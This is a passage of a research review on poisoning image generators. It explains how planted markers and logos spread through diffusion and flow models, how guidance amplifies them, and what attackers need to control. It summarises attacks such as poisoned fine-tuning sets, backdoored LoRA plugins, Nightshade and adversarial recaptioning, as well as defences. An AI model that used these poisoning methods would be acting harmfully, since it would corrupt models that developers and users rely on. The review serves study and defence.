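Samplers only approximate the tilted distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran prove that two standard samplers can both miss it. In one of their examples, the tilted distribution has a variance of 0.33 at a scale of 5. With the same network, label and scale, a sampler that adds noise at each step produces a variance of 0.22, and one that doesn't produces 0.06. The 86% in the example above therefore indicates the direction of the effect but is not a forecast.

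Under a different model, guidance can make the marker less common. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, assume that the prediction without a label is much cruder than the prediction with one, and model it as a single blurred cloud of pictures. They find that guidance then concentrates the output around the picture the generator would produce from a starting noise of exactly zero. If most pictures in a class are unmarked, that picture will be unmarked too. In a one-dimensional case with two well-separated groups, 30% marked and 70% unmarked, their result gives a marker rate of about 23% at a guidance scale of 2. However, this model puts the centre of the cloud midway between marked and unmarked pictures, which fits poorly when most classes lack the marker.

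The tilt and the cloud model make different predictions about when a marker becomes more common. Under the tilt, this happens if the marker's share in the class is higher than its share in the whole collection, even if most of the class is unmarked. Under the cloud model, it happens only if most of the class is marked.

Kim and colleagues' coloured digits provide some evidence. As the guidance scale rose, the shares of red moved away from the training shares, with about two thirds of the movement between the two lowest scales. Comparing the output at a scale of 5 with the unguided output, they estimated that a digit with 45% red would have kept the same share. The tilt formula puts this point at the overall share of red. That share was 50%, so the majority account puts the point in the same place.

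In the same experiment, Kim and colleagues also tried an older kind of guidance that uses a separate classifier. They trained one classifier on the original digits and another on digits with the colour shares reversed. The same diffusion model shifted in opposite directions depending on which classifier guided it, which a rule that always favours the majority can't explain.

The researchers found a related pattern in pictures of people at work. Guidance left the share of women unchanged when it was about 61% in Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% in FLUX.2, both text-to-image models. After the researchers shifted the blank prompt toward men, the shares at which guidance had no effect moved to 52% and 50%. These results support the tilt as an explanation for the direction of change, though gender and the colour of a whole digit are much more prominent features than a small plus.

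Pan and colleagues found that stronger guidance raised the marker rate, particularly when the poison rate was high, but that the poison rate mattered more. Their main experiments used a guidance weight of 5, so the marker rates they report, which are well above the share of marked training images, combine the effects of training and guidance.

Researchers still dispute why guidance improves pictures. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) describes the mechanism as poorly understood and finds that, at the scales used in practice, guidance improves the finished pictures but worsens the network's estimate of the average answer. The argument about the best denoiser therefore applies to unguided generation, and the effect of guidance on a plus has to be measured.

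### GANs and flow matching

In a GAN, the discriminator pushes the generator to draw the marker as often as it appears in the real pictures. Suppose 5% of the real pictures have a plus and the generator never draws one. Any picture with a plus must then be real, so the generator can fool the discriminator more often by adding a plus to some of its pictures. If it adds a plus to 20% of them, four out of five pluses in an equal mix of real and generated pictures are fake, so a plus becomes evidence that a picture is generated. At 5%, the plus doesn't help the discriminator tell real pictures from generated ones. This matching rate is part of the equilibrium in the proof by Goodfellow and colleagues. In practice, GANs sometimes fail to produce rare kinds of picture at all, so a marker on a small share of the data could be missing from the generator's output.

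For flow matching, the derivation is nearly the same as for diffusion. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal velocity as an average over all training pictures, each weighted by how likely it is to have led to the current noisy image. Separating the marked pictures from the unmarked ones turns this into a weighted average of two velocities, where $\lambda$ means the same as before. Pfrommer and colleagues prove a formula of this kind for mixtures of bell-shaped clusters. A perfect flow matching model should therefore also have a marker rate of $\rho$.

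There is less experimental evidence for flow-based generators than for diffusion models. Xu and colleagues call the evidence on how backdoors spread through generated data "heavily diffusion-centered" and consider it unclear whether the conclusions apply to flow-based generators. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2 are flow-based, so the gender results of Kim and colleagues show that guidance can shift the proportions in such a model's output, but Kim and colleagues did not test a planted marker.

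## What must the attacker control, and what does the attacker gain?

In most of the experiments described so far, the researchers controlled the whole training set. A real attacker first has to get marked pictures into a collection that someone else will train on. Security researchers describe this situation with a threat model, which lists assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows, can change and can spend, and about what the victim does and fails to check.

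An attacker using the plus wants a generator that draws normal dogs with a "+" on as many of them as possible. The attacker doesn't need to know which network the developer will train, because the same stamp works for all of them, but it helps to know how the developer crops and compresses pictures. A data-only attacker has to act before training starts and can't correct mistakes afterwards. Stamping pictures takes almost no effort, so most of the work is getting them into the collection. The victim downloads the pictures, perhaps filters them, trains the model, looks at some output and releases the model. The attack fails if someone notices the plus during this process and removes it.

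Published threat models differ mainly in what the attacker can change. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can add a small number of captioned pictures to the training set but has no access to the training process or the finished model. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) assumes a relatively unskilled attacker who can change some pictures on the web but not their captions in the dataset.

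### Four possible attackers

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Is changing data enough? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor to a scraped collection | Some pictures, sometimes their captions | Yes, if enough pictures get in | The marked share is usually tiny |
| Publisher of a fine-tuning set | Every picture and caption in the set | Yes | The developer can look through a small set |
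| Participant in federated training | Their own pictures and their own copy of the training program | Probably | The other participants have to admit them |
| Publisher of a finished model | Data, training and weights | Yes, but the publisher can do more | Users have to choose the model |

An attacker who contributes to a scraped collection has the least control but could affect the most developers, since many may train on the same collection. This attacker can post pictures stamped with the marker online but can't make a developer collect them or stop a filter from discarding them.

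The publisher of a fine-tuning set can mark any share of the pictures and write all the captions. According to *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), existing poisoning attacks on text-to-image models are mostly limited to the fine-tuning stage. But a person can look through 500 pictures in a few minutes and would easily notice a plus sign on 50 of them, though a developer might take it for a photographer's mark and leave it in.

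A participant in federated training has an advantage because the other participants never see its pictures. If four hospitals hold equal shares of the data and one marks all its pictures, a quarter of the total is marked. With 40 participants, the share falls to 2.5%. In Ozdayi and colleagues' experiment with a federated classifier, changing the data was enough, and a separate experiment tried the same approach on GANs. A participant also runs the training program locally and could tamper with it. Joining is the hard part, since a group of hospitals would normally know who its members are.

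An attacker who publishes a finished model doesn't need to get anything past a developer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this route in *Customization under Fire* using LoRA plugins, small files that add a style or a character to an existing image generator. Users usually choose plugins by their preview images, titles and ratings, and have no practical way to inspect them for hidden behaviour. The sharing platforms check the previews and text but lack tools for examining the weights. Chen and colleagues report that their poisoned plugins passed the checks on Civitai and LibLib, and that the planted behaviour worked almost every time, even after more than five rounds of merging plugins, a common practice among users.

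That is strong evidence that the distribution route works, but weaker evidence about marked data, because Chen and colleagues also changed the training method and made the planted behaviour appear only under a particular condition. A plugin that drew a plus on every dog could pass the same checks if its publisher picked previews without the plus, but its users would soon see it.

Some threat models require the attacker to change the model's input after release. In *TEMPO-Diffusion*, Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) consider attacks that depend on special starting noise impractical, because an attacker can't access the noise on a victim's own machine. A marker tied to an ordinary prompt doesn't require this access.

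### How exposed are web-scale collections?

Many large image collections are lists of web addresses and captions. Each developer downloads the pictures separately, and some may have changed since the curators compiled the list. In a 2023 study that did not poison any dataset, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker with $60 could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used lists. They found a related weakness in collections built from periodic snapshots of websites that anyone can edit, because a snapshot can preserve a malicious edit after moderators have removed it from the site.

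For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 pictures. If they all carried a plus and covered the same mix of subjects as the rest of the collection, the expected marker rate would be one picture in 10,000. Concentrating the marks on dogs would raise the rate for dogs, but this attacker can use only the pictures within reach, with their existing captions.

Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a model that matches pictures with text. The model gave a chosen picture the attacker's label in 60% of trials. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Neither test involved a generator, and changing how a model classifies one chosen picture is a much narrower task than making a generator draw a plus on new pictures.

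The proposed remedy for changed pictures is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. The curators publish a hash for each picture, and the downloading program discards pictures that don't match. For snapshots, curators can copy pages in random order or hold each snapshot back while moderators review recent edits.

Six of the ten datasets in the original study, including LAION-400M, now come with hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added a checking option to the most popular downloading program. However, three large datasets released after their warning had no hashes. Strict checking can also discard usable pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have rejected about three fifths of the surviving pictures, many of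 which had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing.

Hashes don't protect against pictures that were already marked when the curators collected them. An attacker can openly post marked pictures before collection, and they will pass the check because the files haven't changed since.

Carlini and colleagues checked two datasets for signs that someone had already exploited the first weakness and found no malicious case. The closest match was a website whose new owner returned an advertisement in place of every picture. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, still cites the $60 figure as evidence that web-scale poisoning is practical. That price dates from 2023, though, and developers who check the new hashes are no longer exposed in the same way. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, call manipulating massive public datasets impractical.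 Both views can be right if an attacker can reach a small share of a large collection but has little choice over which pictures that share includes.

### Automatic captions as a way in

Developers increasingly replace online captions with ones written by a vision-language model, a program that produces text about a picture. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13 text-to-image models and found usable documentation for ten. Nine of the ten used pictures from the internet. Every documented model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 used automatic captions, and all developers except OpenAI and Google used a publicly available captioning model.

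Recaptioning training images with a model blocks the simplest kind of false label. If an attacker captions a picture of a statue as "a cat", the captioning model replaces the text with a correct description. Wu and colleagues get around this by changing the picture's pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, until the captioning model describes the statue as a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pairs draws statues when a user asks for a cat.

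The method produced the desired false captions more than 70% of the time on each of the three public captioning models tested. The resulting pictures corrupted the output for the chosen prompts in 94% to 99% of cases across three generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX. In the main experiments the attacker had full access to the captioning model, which is realistic when the model is public. Without that access, the attack still succeeded more than 73% of the time against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft. The more recent *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) misled captioning models by changing about 1% of each picture.

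Developers can transform the pictures before captioning them. This disrupted most of the hidden changes that Wu and colleagues made, but the attacker can prepare for basic transformations, and stronger cleaning methods made the captions worse.

Automatic captions could also affect a plain plus with no hidden changes. If the captioning model writes "a dog on grass with a white plus sign in the corner", the generator can learn to draw the plus only when a prompt mentions it. If the caption is just "a dog on grass", the generator still associates the plus with dogs. A small plus might work better than a large one here because the captioning model may be less likely to mention it, although a large one survives compression better. This is a guess, since Wu and colleagues tested swapped subjects rather than stamped marks.

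### Why the total size of the collection can mislead

Suppose an attacker marks 1,000 dog pictures in a collection of 400 million that contains 200,000 dog pictures. The poison rate is 0.00025% of the collection but 0.5% of the dog pictures. If the developer adds another 400 million pictures, all of furniture, the rate for the collection halves and the rate for dog pictures stays the same. Only the rate for dog pictures sets the baseline for how often a user who asks for a dog gets the marker.

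Shan and colleagues argued that an attacker who wants to corrupt one prompt has to compete only with the clean pictures related to it. They measured how many pictures were linked to each concept, meaning a subject or style that a prompt can name, in a collection of about 600 million captioned pictures. More than 92% of concepts were each linked to less than 0.04% of the pictures, or fewer than 240,000.

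Nightshade, an attack by Shan and colleagues, changes pictures so that they look normal to people and still match their captions but have hidden features of another subject. A picture captioned "dog" might look like a dog to a person, while the generator's encoder computes features for it that resemble a cat's. After training on enough of these pictures, the generator draws cats for "dog". Shan and colleagues tested one generator trained from scratch on a million pictures and three existing generators that they trained further on 100,000. Fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to control what SDXL drew for a prompt. That result comes from further training on a fairly small set, where each concept had few clean pictures to offset the poisoned ones, so it doesn't apply directly to training SDXL from scratch.

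The number of poisoned pictures Nightshade needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and averaged about 2% of that number. It needed so few because Shan and colleagues optimised each one to affect training strongly. The per-concept argument still applies to a plain plus, but the 2% figure doesn't, because the same share would give a baseline marker rate of only about 2%.

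Later work supports parts of this account. Wu and colleagues also corrupted individual prompts with a small number of pictures, but their study isn't independent confirmation because four of the six *Nightshade* researchers worked on it. Shan and colleagues reported that the damage spread to related prompts, and *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) describes a similar spread in a different attack and identifies conceptual similarity as an important factor. This spread makes an attack easier to notice. Shan and colleagues also found that poisoning many unrelated concepts at once could leave a generator unable to draw meaningful images. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) confirms this collapse and offers an explanation.

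### Is a fixed number of pictures enough?

Research on language models seems at first to contradict the per-concept rule. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set, in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. A hundred documents weren't enough, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

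Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test on image generators. The nearest evidence comes from models that match pictures with text. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) kept the poison rate fixed while enlarging the dataset, and found that the attack's success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples, then levelled off. The rate alone didn't determine success. But the number of clean examples also grew, so the experiment doesn't show that a fixed number of poisoned examples would work at every dataset size.

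The trigger may explain why the results for language models and Nightshade differ. Clean documents practically never contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them doesn't dilute what the model learns about it. Clean dog pictures do have "dog" in their captions, so adding more of them lowers the baseline marker rate. With 250 marked dogs, the rate is 5% if there are 5,000 dog pictures in total and 0.5% if there are 50,000. A near-constant number of marked pictures might therefore be enough to tie the plus to a rare caption word but not to "dog", though only an experiment could confirm this.

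What the attacker must control also depends on the attacker's goal. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied poisoning that damages language models generally, without a trigger. The harm to ordinary performance rose with the poison rate, approximately as a power law whose steepness depended on model size and training length. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* presents it as a general finding that the absolute number of poisoned samples matters, which is a broader claim than these results support.

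### What a reproduced marker is worth

Advertising is the clearest motive. A company logo in generated pictures reaches every user who types the right prompt. Jang and colleagues showed that poisoned data can place logos without a trigger. Chen and colleagues think poisoned plugins are likely to be used for promotions and political propaganda, such as putting a politician's face into heroic scenes.

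An attacker can also use a marker to deface a competitor's product. The competitor may have to withdraw the generator, find the marked pictures and train again, which costs far more than stamping the pictures. Shan and colleagues propose that artists impose similar costs as a defense, by using Nightshade against companies that ignore requests not to collect their work. Training on that work without permission would then become risky.

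A familiar mark can mislead people about where a picture came from. If the plus were a news agency's logo, a viewer might mistake a generated picture for one of the agency's photographs. People might also think the developer had trained on the agency's archive, when the attacker had stamped the logo on unrelated pictures.

The marked output may be useful to an attacker even if no one looks at it closely. Developers use generated pictures to train other models, and a classifier trained on marked dogs may learn to associate the plus with the label "dog". An attacker could then add a plus to a picture of something else to make the classifier label it "dog". *TEMPO-Diffusion* and *Data-Chain Backdoor* both describe this attack, which requires no access to the classifier or its training set.

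### Isn't a visible plus too easy to notice?

If 5% of generated dogs have a plus, a developer who looks at 100 dog pictures has a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one plus. But a text-to-image model can draw thousands of subjects. If a reviewer checks 1,000 pictures of random subjects and only five show dogs, the chance of seeing a plus is about 23%. Once the generator is public, users will find the plus quickly. Discovery would end an attack that depended on secrecy, but an advertiser or a vandal would already have got some of what they wanted.

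The usual reply is that researchers use a simple mark such as a plus because a detector can count it, not because they expect an attacker to use one. The count gives an idea of what would happen with a less obvious logo or a hidden pattern. This is reasonable for the basic question of whether a generator picks up a repeated feature from its training data even if the training program is unchanged, because the argument about proportions in the previous section applies to any feature the network can learn, visible or not.

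The comparison is less reliable for estimating how many pictures an attacker needs, because faint patterns can be much harder to plant. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the ordinary way on pictures with a subtle pattern from an earlier attack, then trained classifiers on its output. The pattern fooled those classifiers only 2.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the model's earlier training, which makes it resist new fine detail, and to the encoder and denoising steps, which smooth it away. Smoothing should affect a bold plus less, so an experiment with one could exaggerate the threat from faint patterns.

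It could also underestimate other attacks. Nightshade's changes are hard for people to see, but Shan and colleagues designed them to influence training more strongly than an ordinary picture would. A politician's face, unlike the plus, looks different in every picture, but an existing generator may already be able to draw it.

Results about detecting simple markers transfer least well to markers that blend into the picture. A program that finds every white plus in a collection may miss a logo printed on a coffee cup, and a person checking the pictures could easily assume the cup belongs in the scene.

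## What happens when marked images also carry a false label?

An attacker who stamps a plus on a picture of a church and labels it "dog" puts two errors into the training set. A user who asks for a dog may then get a church with a plus on it or a dog with a plus on it. Most of the measurements of this combination come from a 2023 study by Pan and colleagues, revised in 2024. They listed five earlier attacks on diffusion models. All five changed the training objective, and three also changed the sampling process. Pan and colleagues tested whether an attack could succeed with the older BadNets recipe, which changes only the data.

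### How the experiment worked

Pan and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on two small photo collections, ImageNette and Caltech15. Caltech15 has 200 pictures in each of its 15 classes. As with the CIFAR-10 deer, they stamped only pictures from outside the target class and relabelled them as that class, which was garbage trucks in ImageNette and binoculars in Caltech15. They poisoned 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training set, using either the square or the faint Hello Kitty as the marker.

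After training, they prompted each model for the target class. They used their marker detector and a second classifier that identified the object to sort the images into four groups, by whether each showed the right object and whether it had the marker.

The poisoned models seemed to work normally on other prompts, both on ImageNette and on other datasets. On CIFAR-10, the normal model had an FID of 5.87, and the models poisoned with the two markers had FIDs of 5.46 and 6.01. On Caltech15, the normal model had an FID of 46.49, and the poisoned models had 44.26 and 45.35. Poisoning improved some scores and worsened others, which looks more like ordinary variation between training runs than damage.

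### What share of the target class was marked?

The baseline is again the marked share of the target class, not the poison rate for the whole collection. In Caltech15, the attacker marks 300 of the 3,000 pictures and labels them "binoculars". That class also has 200 genuine pictures, so the marked share is 60%. In CIFAR-10, the attacker adds 5,000 marked pictures to 5,000 genuine pictures of deer, which makes the share 50%. ImageNette has 9,469 training pictures, including 961 of garbage trucks, and adding 947 marked pictures to that class makes the share 49.6%.

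Pan and colleagues plot these baselines in their charts. The formula in their appendix gives slightly lower shares, 47% for CIFAR-10 and ImageNette and 58% for Caltech15, but the choice between the two sets of baselines barely affects the conclusions. Even at a poison rate of 1%, marked images make up 9% of the target class in CIFAR-10 and ImageNette and 13% in Caltech15.

### What the poisoned models drew

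The table gives the results for the target prompt at a 10% poison rate, as percentages of the generated pictures. The last column is the share of the target class's training images that carry the marker.

| Collection and marker | Wrong object, marked | Right object, marked | Wrong object, unmarked | Right object, unmarked | Marker rate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 54.0 | 19.4 | 0.5 | 26.1 | 73.4 | 49.6 |
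| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 52.1 | 7.8 | 0.7 | 39.4 | 59.9 | 49.6 |
| Caltech15, square | 69.6 | 24.4 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 94.0 | 60.0 |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 52.8 | 20.6 | 4.5 | 22.1 | 73.4 | 60.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.8 | 18.6 | 0.1 | 11.5 | 88.4 | 50.0 |

The marker rate is above the baseline in every row, by 10 to 38 percentage points. This amplification is much smaller than comparing 73.4% with 10% would suggest.

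More surprisingly, the model also put the marker on correctly drawn objects. No genuine garbage truck in the training set carried the square, yet 43% of the correctly drawn trucks in the ImageNette output did (19.4 out of 45.5). The model had partly separated the marker from the objects it appeared on in training and associated it with the caption. An attacker who adds a plus to pictures of churches and labels them "dog" can therefore make the model generate dogs with pluses on them.

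Other markers gave similar results on ImageNette. The marker rate was 69.4% for a single-colour patch, the closest of these markers to a plain plus, and 74.0% for a picture of a bomb.

Pan and colleagues also tried 500 captioned pictures from LAION. They stamped pictures without dogs and rewrote the captions so that the subject became a dog. The marker then appeared in 72.2% of generated pictures when it was the square and 75.6% when it was Hello Kitty. This shows that the attack doesn't need a dataset sorted into neat classes, but it is poor evidence of amplification. With 50 marked pictures and only 19 genuine dogs, 72% of the training pictures captioned as dogs would already carry the marker, and a random sample of 500 web pictures could easily contain fewer than 19 dogs.

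### What do false labels do on their own?

To separate the effect of the false labels from that of the marker, Pan and colleagues relabelled 10% of ImageNette without stamping anything. When they asked for a garbage truck, 51.8% of the pictures showed something else. When they also stamped the relabelled images with the square, the share was 54.5%. Two samples of 1,000 pictures can differ by that much through chance, so the marker seems to add little or nothing to the effect of the false labels.

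The 51.8% is also close to the share of false trucks in the training data. The model therefore reproduced the mix of right and wrong objects fairly closely, but it drew the marker much more often than expected from that mix.

The marker can appear in generated pictures even when the marked training images are correctly labeled. Pan and colleagues tested a clean-label attack designed for classifiers, which adds slight noise as well as the marker. At a poison rate of 5%, the marker appeared in 82% of the generated pictures, and none showed the wrong object. If the 5% was a share of the whole collection and all the poisoned images were in the target class, about half of that class was marked, so the 82% would also be amplification.

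### How does the effect change with the poison rate?

At a 5% poison rate, the baselines were 33.0% on ImageNette and 42.9% on Caltech15, well below the marker rates of 50.2% and 90.4% for randomly chosen pictures with the square. Doubling the poison rate to 10% raised the Caltech15 marker rate, which was already close to its ceiling, by less than four points.

At a poison rate of 1%, most marked pictures showed the right object, and at 10% most showed the wrong one. Pan and colleagues call this shift a "phase transition" and attribute most of the amplification at high poison rates to pictures of the wrong object.

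The paper's own results suggest the opposite once each group's share of the training data is subtracted from its share of the output. On ImageNette with the square at 10%, marked pictures of the wrong object made up 54.0% of the output, only 4.4 points more than their share of the training data. Marked pictures of the right object made up 19.4% of the output but none of the training data, so they account for 19.4 of the 23.8 points of amplification. They also account for most of the amplification in the other three Stable Diffusion rows of the table, and for about half of it on CIFAR-10. With Hello Kitty on Caltech15, marked pictures of the wrong object were rarer in the output than in the training data (52.8% against 60.0%).

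The wrong objects become more common mainly because the attacker has put more of them under the target label. Four poison rates are too few to tell a sudden transition from a gradual change.

The settings used at generation had a large effect. Pan and colleagues varied the guidance weight for the ImageNette model poisoned with the square at 10%:

| Guidance weight | Wrong object, marked (%) | Right object, marked (%) | Marker rate (%) |
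|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 52.4 | 13.0 | 65.4 |
| 5 | 54.0 | 19.4 | 73.4 |
| 10 | 55.1 | 22.6 | 77.7 |

At the lowest guidance weight, the marker rate was only five points above the baseline of 49.6%, and the share of marked wrong objects matched the training data almost exactly. Most of the amplification in this case therefore seems to come from guidance rather than from what the network learned.

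The sampler also affected how often the marker appeared. On CIFAR-10, the more random sampler reduced the overall marker rate from 88.4% to 63.5%, removing about two thirds of the amplification above the 50% baseline.

### Could errors in the sorting explain the result?

The published version of the study reports the variation across five independent experiments, and chance shifts the results from a sample of 1,000 pictures by only about three percentage points either way. The classifiers that sorted the pictures are a bigger concern, because Pan and colleagues tested the marker detector's accuracy on photographs and then used the detector on generated pictures.

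The Caltech15 results give some indication of how often the detector misses a marker. Every wrong object labelled "binoculars" in the training set carried the marker, yet 3.5% to 4.5% of the generated images appeared to show a wrong object without one. The generator may have left the marker out of some of these images. If the marker was present in all of them, the detector missed it on 5% of the marked wrong objects with the square and 8% with Hello Kitty. Such misses would make the true marker rate higher than reported, so they can't account for the amplification.

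False alarms could inflate the count of marked trucks, because the relabelled pictures in the detector's training data may have taught it to treat a truck as a sign of the marker. The guidance results limit how large this error can be. At a weight of 1, about half the pictures were not marked wrong objects, and the detector found the marker on only about 11% of those. If every one of these was a false alarm and the same error rate applied at a weight of 5, about 16 of the 19.4 points of marked trucks would remain, so the result for the square looks reliable. The same correction would remove about half of the amplification with Hello Kitty on ImageNette, which was only 10 points.

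Pan and colleagues also write that the marker did not appear in the output of the model trained with false labels alone. If they checked this with the same detector, it is unlikely to give frequent false alarms.

The collections are also very small compared with those used to train commercial generators. Fine-tuning showed the model each picture 50 times, including the 300 marked ones in Caltech15. The poison rates of 1% or more are at least a hundred times the 0.01% that Carlini and colleagues considered cheap to reach in a web-scale collection. The study is good evidence about what happens when someone fine-tunes a model on a few thousand pictures from an untrusted source, but weak evidence about models trained on hundreds of millions.

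### Can the generated pictures help a defender?

Pan and colleagues also looked for ways to use a poisoned generator to protect image classifiers. They began with three existing methods for finding poisoned pictures. Cognitive Distillation, for example, searches for the smallest part of a picture that preserves a classifier's output. If that part is tiny, it may be a planted patch.

They ran each method on the training pictures and on the same number of generated ones, and scored it by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was higher on the generated pictures in all 54 comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.252. On ImageNette with Hello Kitty at 5%, Cognitive Distillation scored 0.561 on the training pictures and 0.766 on the generated ones. At 1%, it reached only 0.581 on the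 generated ones, close to guessing.

Pan and colleagues attribute the gains to the larger number of markers in the output, but this can't fully explain them, because AUROC compares one poisoned picture with one clean one and doesn't depend on how common each kind is. The generated markers, or the clean pictures around them, may also be more uniform than the originals. Finding the marker in generated pictures warns a developer that the training collection is poisoned, but the developer still has to find the marked pictures in it.

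The next experiment was to train a classifier on the generator's output instead of the poisoned collection. The table shows how often a marked picture fooled this classifier, averaged over five runs. WaNet is a subtler attack that warps the picture slightly instead of stamping a marker on it.

| Collection and attack | 1% poison rate: original → generated data | 5% poison rate: original → generated data |
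|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 87.7% → 0.9% | 99.7% → 52.5% |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 67.5% → 0.9% | 97.2% → 10.8% |
| ImageNette, WaNet | 97.2% → 1.6% | 99.7% → 3.2% |
| Caltech15, square | 96.1% → 1.5% | 99.9% → 10.4% |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 81.4% → 42.3% | 95.5% → 65.8% |
| Caltech15, WaNet | 91.0% → 30.5% | 99.8% → 51.6% |

The proposed explanation is that at low poison rates the generator puts the marker mostly on correct objects. A picture of a truck with a square on it, labeled "truck", does not harm a classifier. Pan and colleagues write that the attack's success falls below 2% at a poison rate of 1%, but this holds in only four of the six cases. At 5%, with the square on ImageNette, two other types of classifier still gave the attacker's label to more than 70% of marked pictures.

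The defence also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. At a 1% poison rate with the square, accuracy fell from 99.5% to 97.1% on ImageNette and from 99.8% to 90.4% on Caltech15. The comparison lacks a classifier trained on the output of an unpoisoned generator, which would show how much of that loss comes from using generated pictures at all. The generator may also draw some markers, particularly WaNet's slight bending, too imprecisely for the classifier to learn them, which would protect the classifier just as well but for a different reason.

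A diffusion model can also act as a classifier. The program adds noise to a picture, has the model remove it under each possible label, and picks the label that gives the smallest error. On CIFAR-10 with the square at a 1% poison rate, the attack succeeded 99.4% of the time against an ordinary classifier and 62.4% of the time against a diffusion classifier. The diffusion classifier's advantage nearly disappeared at 5% and 10%, where the attack succeeded against it 97.0% and 98.6% of the time.

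Ignoring the largest errors helped much more. Given a true label other than the target class, the poisoned model predicts a picture without the square, so its errors are largest at the square and count against the true label. Dropping the top 10% of errors cut the attack's success to 13.6%, 39.0% and 45.7% at the three poison rates, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by about three to four points. This method should also work against a small plus-shaped marker, but a faint pattern spread over the whole picture would be harder to drop this way. The reported test used only the square.

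### Does the marker make the model copy more?

Pan and colleagues used a copy-detection network to measure how much stamping near-copied pictures increased copying. The network matched each generated picture with the most similar training picture and scored the resemblance. The highest scores rose from below 0.3 to well above it, and the researchers already saw a striking resemblance at 0.3. They also compared models trained on the same pictures with and without the marker. In the three pairs of examples they show, the scores were 0.544, 0.532 and 0.488 with the marker and 0.308, 0.306 and 0.424 without it.

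These are the closest matches and hand-picked examples, so they don't show how much the marker increases copying on average. A possible difference in training schedules also weakens the related finding that marking duplicates raises the marker rate. The copying experiments used a different schedule from the main ones, but at a 10% poison rate, the results listed for randomly marked pictures are identical to the main experiment's. If only the models with marked duplicates used the new schedule, that change could explain part of the small difference in marker rate.

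### What happened when another team tried it?

Lin and colleagues reran the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2025, using 850 marked pictures, for their benchmark of backdoors in diffusion models. The results were much weaker, with GPT-4o detecting the marker in 34.1% of the pictures it checked. An attack that uses a trigger in the prompt and changes the training objective reached 99.6% in the same benchmark. Pan and colleagues had found a narrower gap when they compared the two methods on 500 pictures of cats and dogs. At a 10% poison rate, the marker rates were 24.8% and 38.4%.

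The rerun model also did badly on ordinary prompts. Its pictures contained 19.5% of the details GPT-4o checked for, compared with 84.5% for the trigger attack, and its FID was 105.2, compared with 21.3. Lin and colleagues suggest the attack performed poorly because they used complex descriptions instead of the "A photo of a ..." template. This may explain part of the drop in the marker rate, but complex descriptions alone didn't stop the other poisoned model from following its prompts.

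Fine-tuning may have damaged the model. The 850 marked pictures are almost exactly a tenth of the ImageNette pictures that don't show garbage trucks, so Lin and colleagues may have fine-tuned on ImageNette. If they used its template captions, the model could have lost some of its ability to follow longer prompts. This is a guess, since they name a LAION subset as the training data for most of their text-to-image attacks. Such damage would also reconcile the two studies, because the normal FID scores in the original study came from prompts for the same few classes that the model had trained on.

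The rerun confirms that poisoned data can put a marker into a generator's pictures without a change to the training objective. It doesn't test amplification, because Lin and colleagues don't report what share of the pictures that match their prompts are marked. *Data-Chain Backdoor*, also from 2025, supports the general finding that diffusion models memorise planted patterns and reproduce them, but it concerns a different attack.

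The size of the effect may also differ on newer models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022. When Lin and colleagues moved the trigger attack from version 1.5 to version 2.0, its success rate fell from 99.6% to 67.7%. They did not report the same comparison for the attack that changes only the data.

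## Can a marker spread with true labels and no trigger?

In the simplest form of the attack, the attacker adds the mark to some training pictures, leaves every label and caption unchanged, and waits for the mark to appear in the pictures that ordinary users generate. The most thorough test of this form is the Silent Branding Attack, in which Jang and colleagues hid logos in the training pictures of text-to-image models.

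They first fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of a toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned the toy. When they then prompted the model for unrelated scenes, such as a campfire, the toy appeared in all the pictures. The model had no particular word to associate with the toy, so it seems to have learned that pictures in general contain one.

The imagined attacker is a company that wants exposure for a new logo. It hides the logo in a good set of pictures and uploads the set to a sharing site, where other people download it for fine-tuning. In the terms used earlier, the company is the publisher of a fine-tuning set.

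### How the logo gets into the pictures

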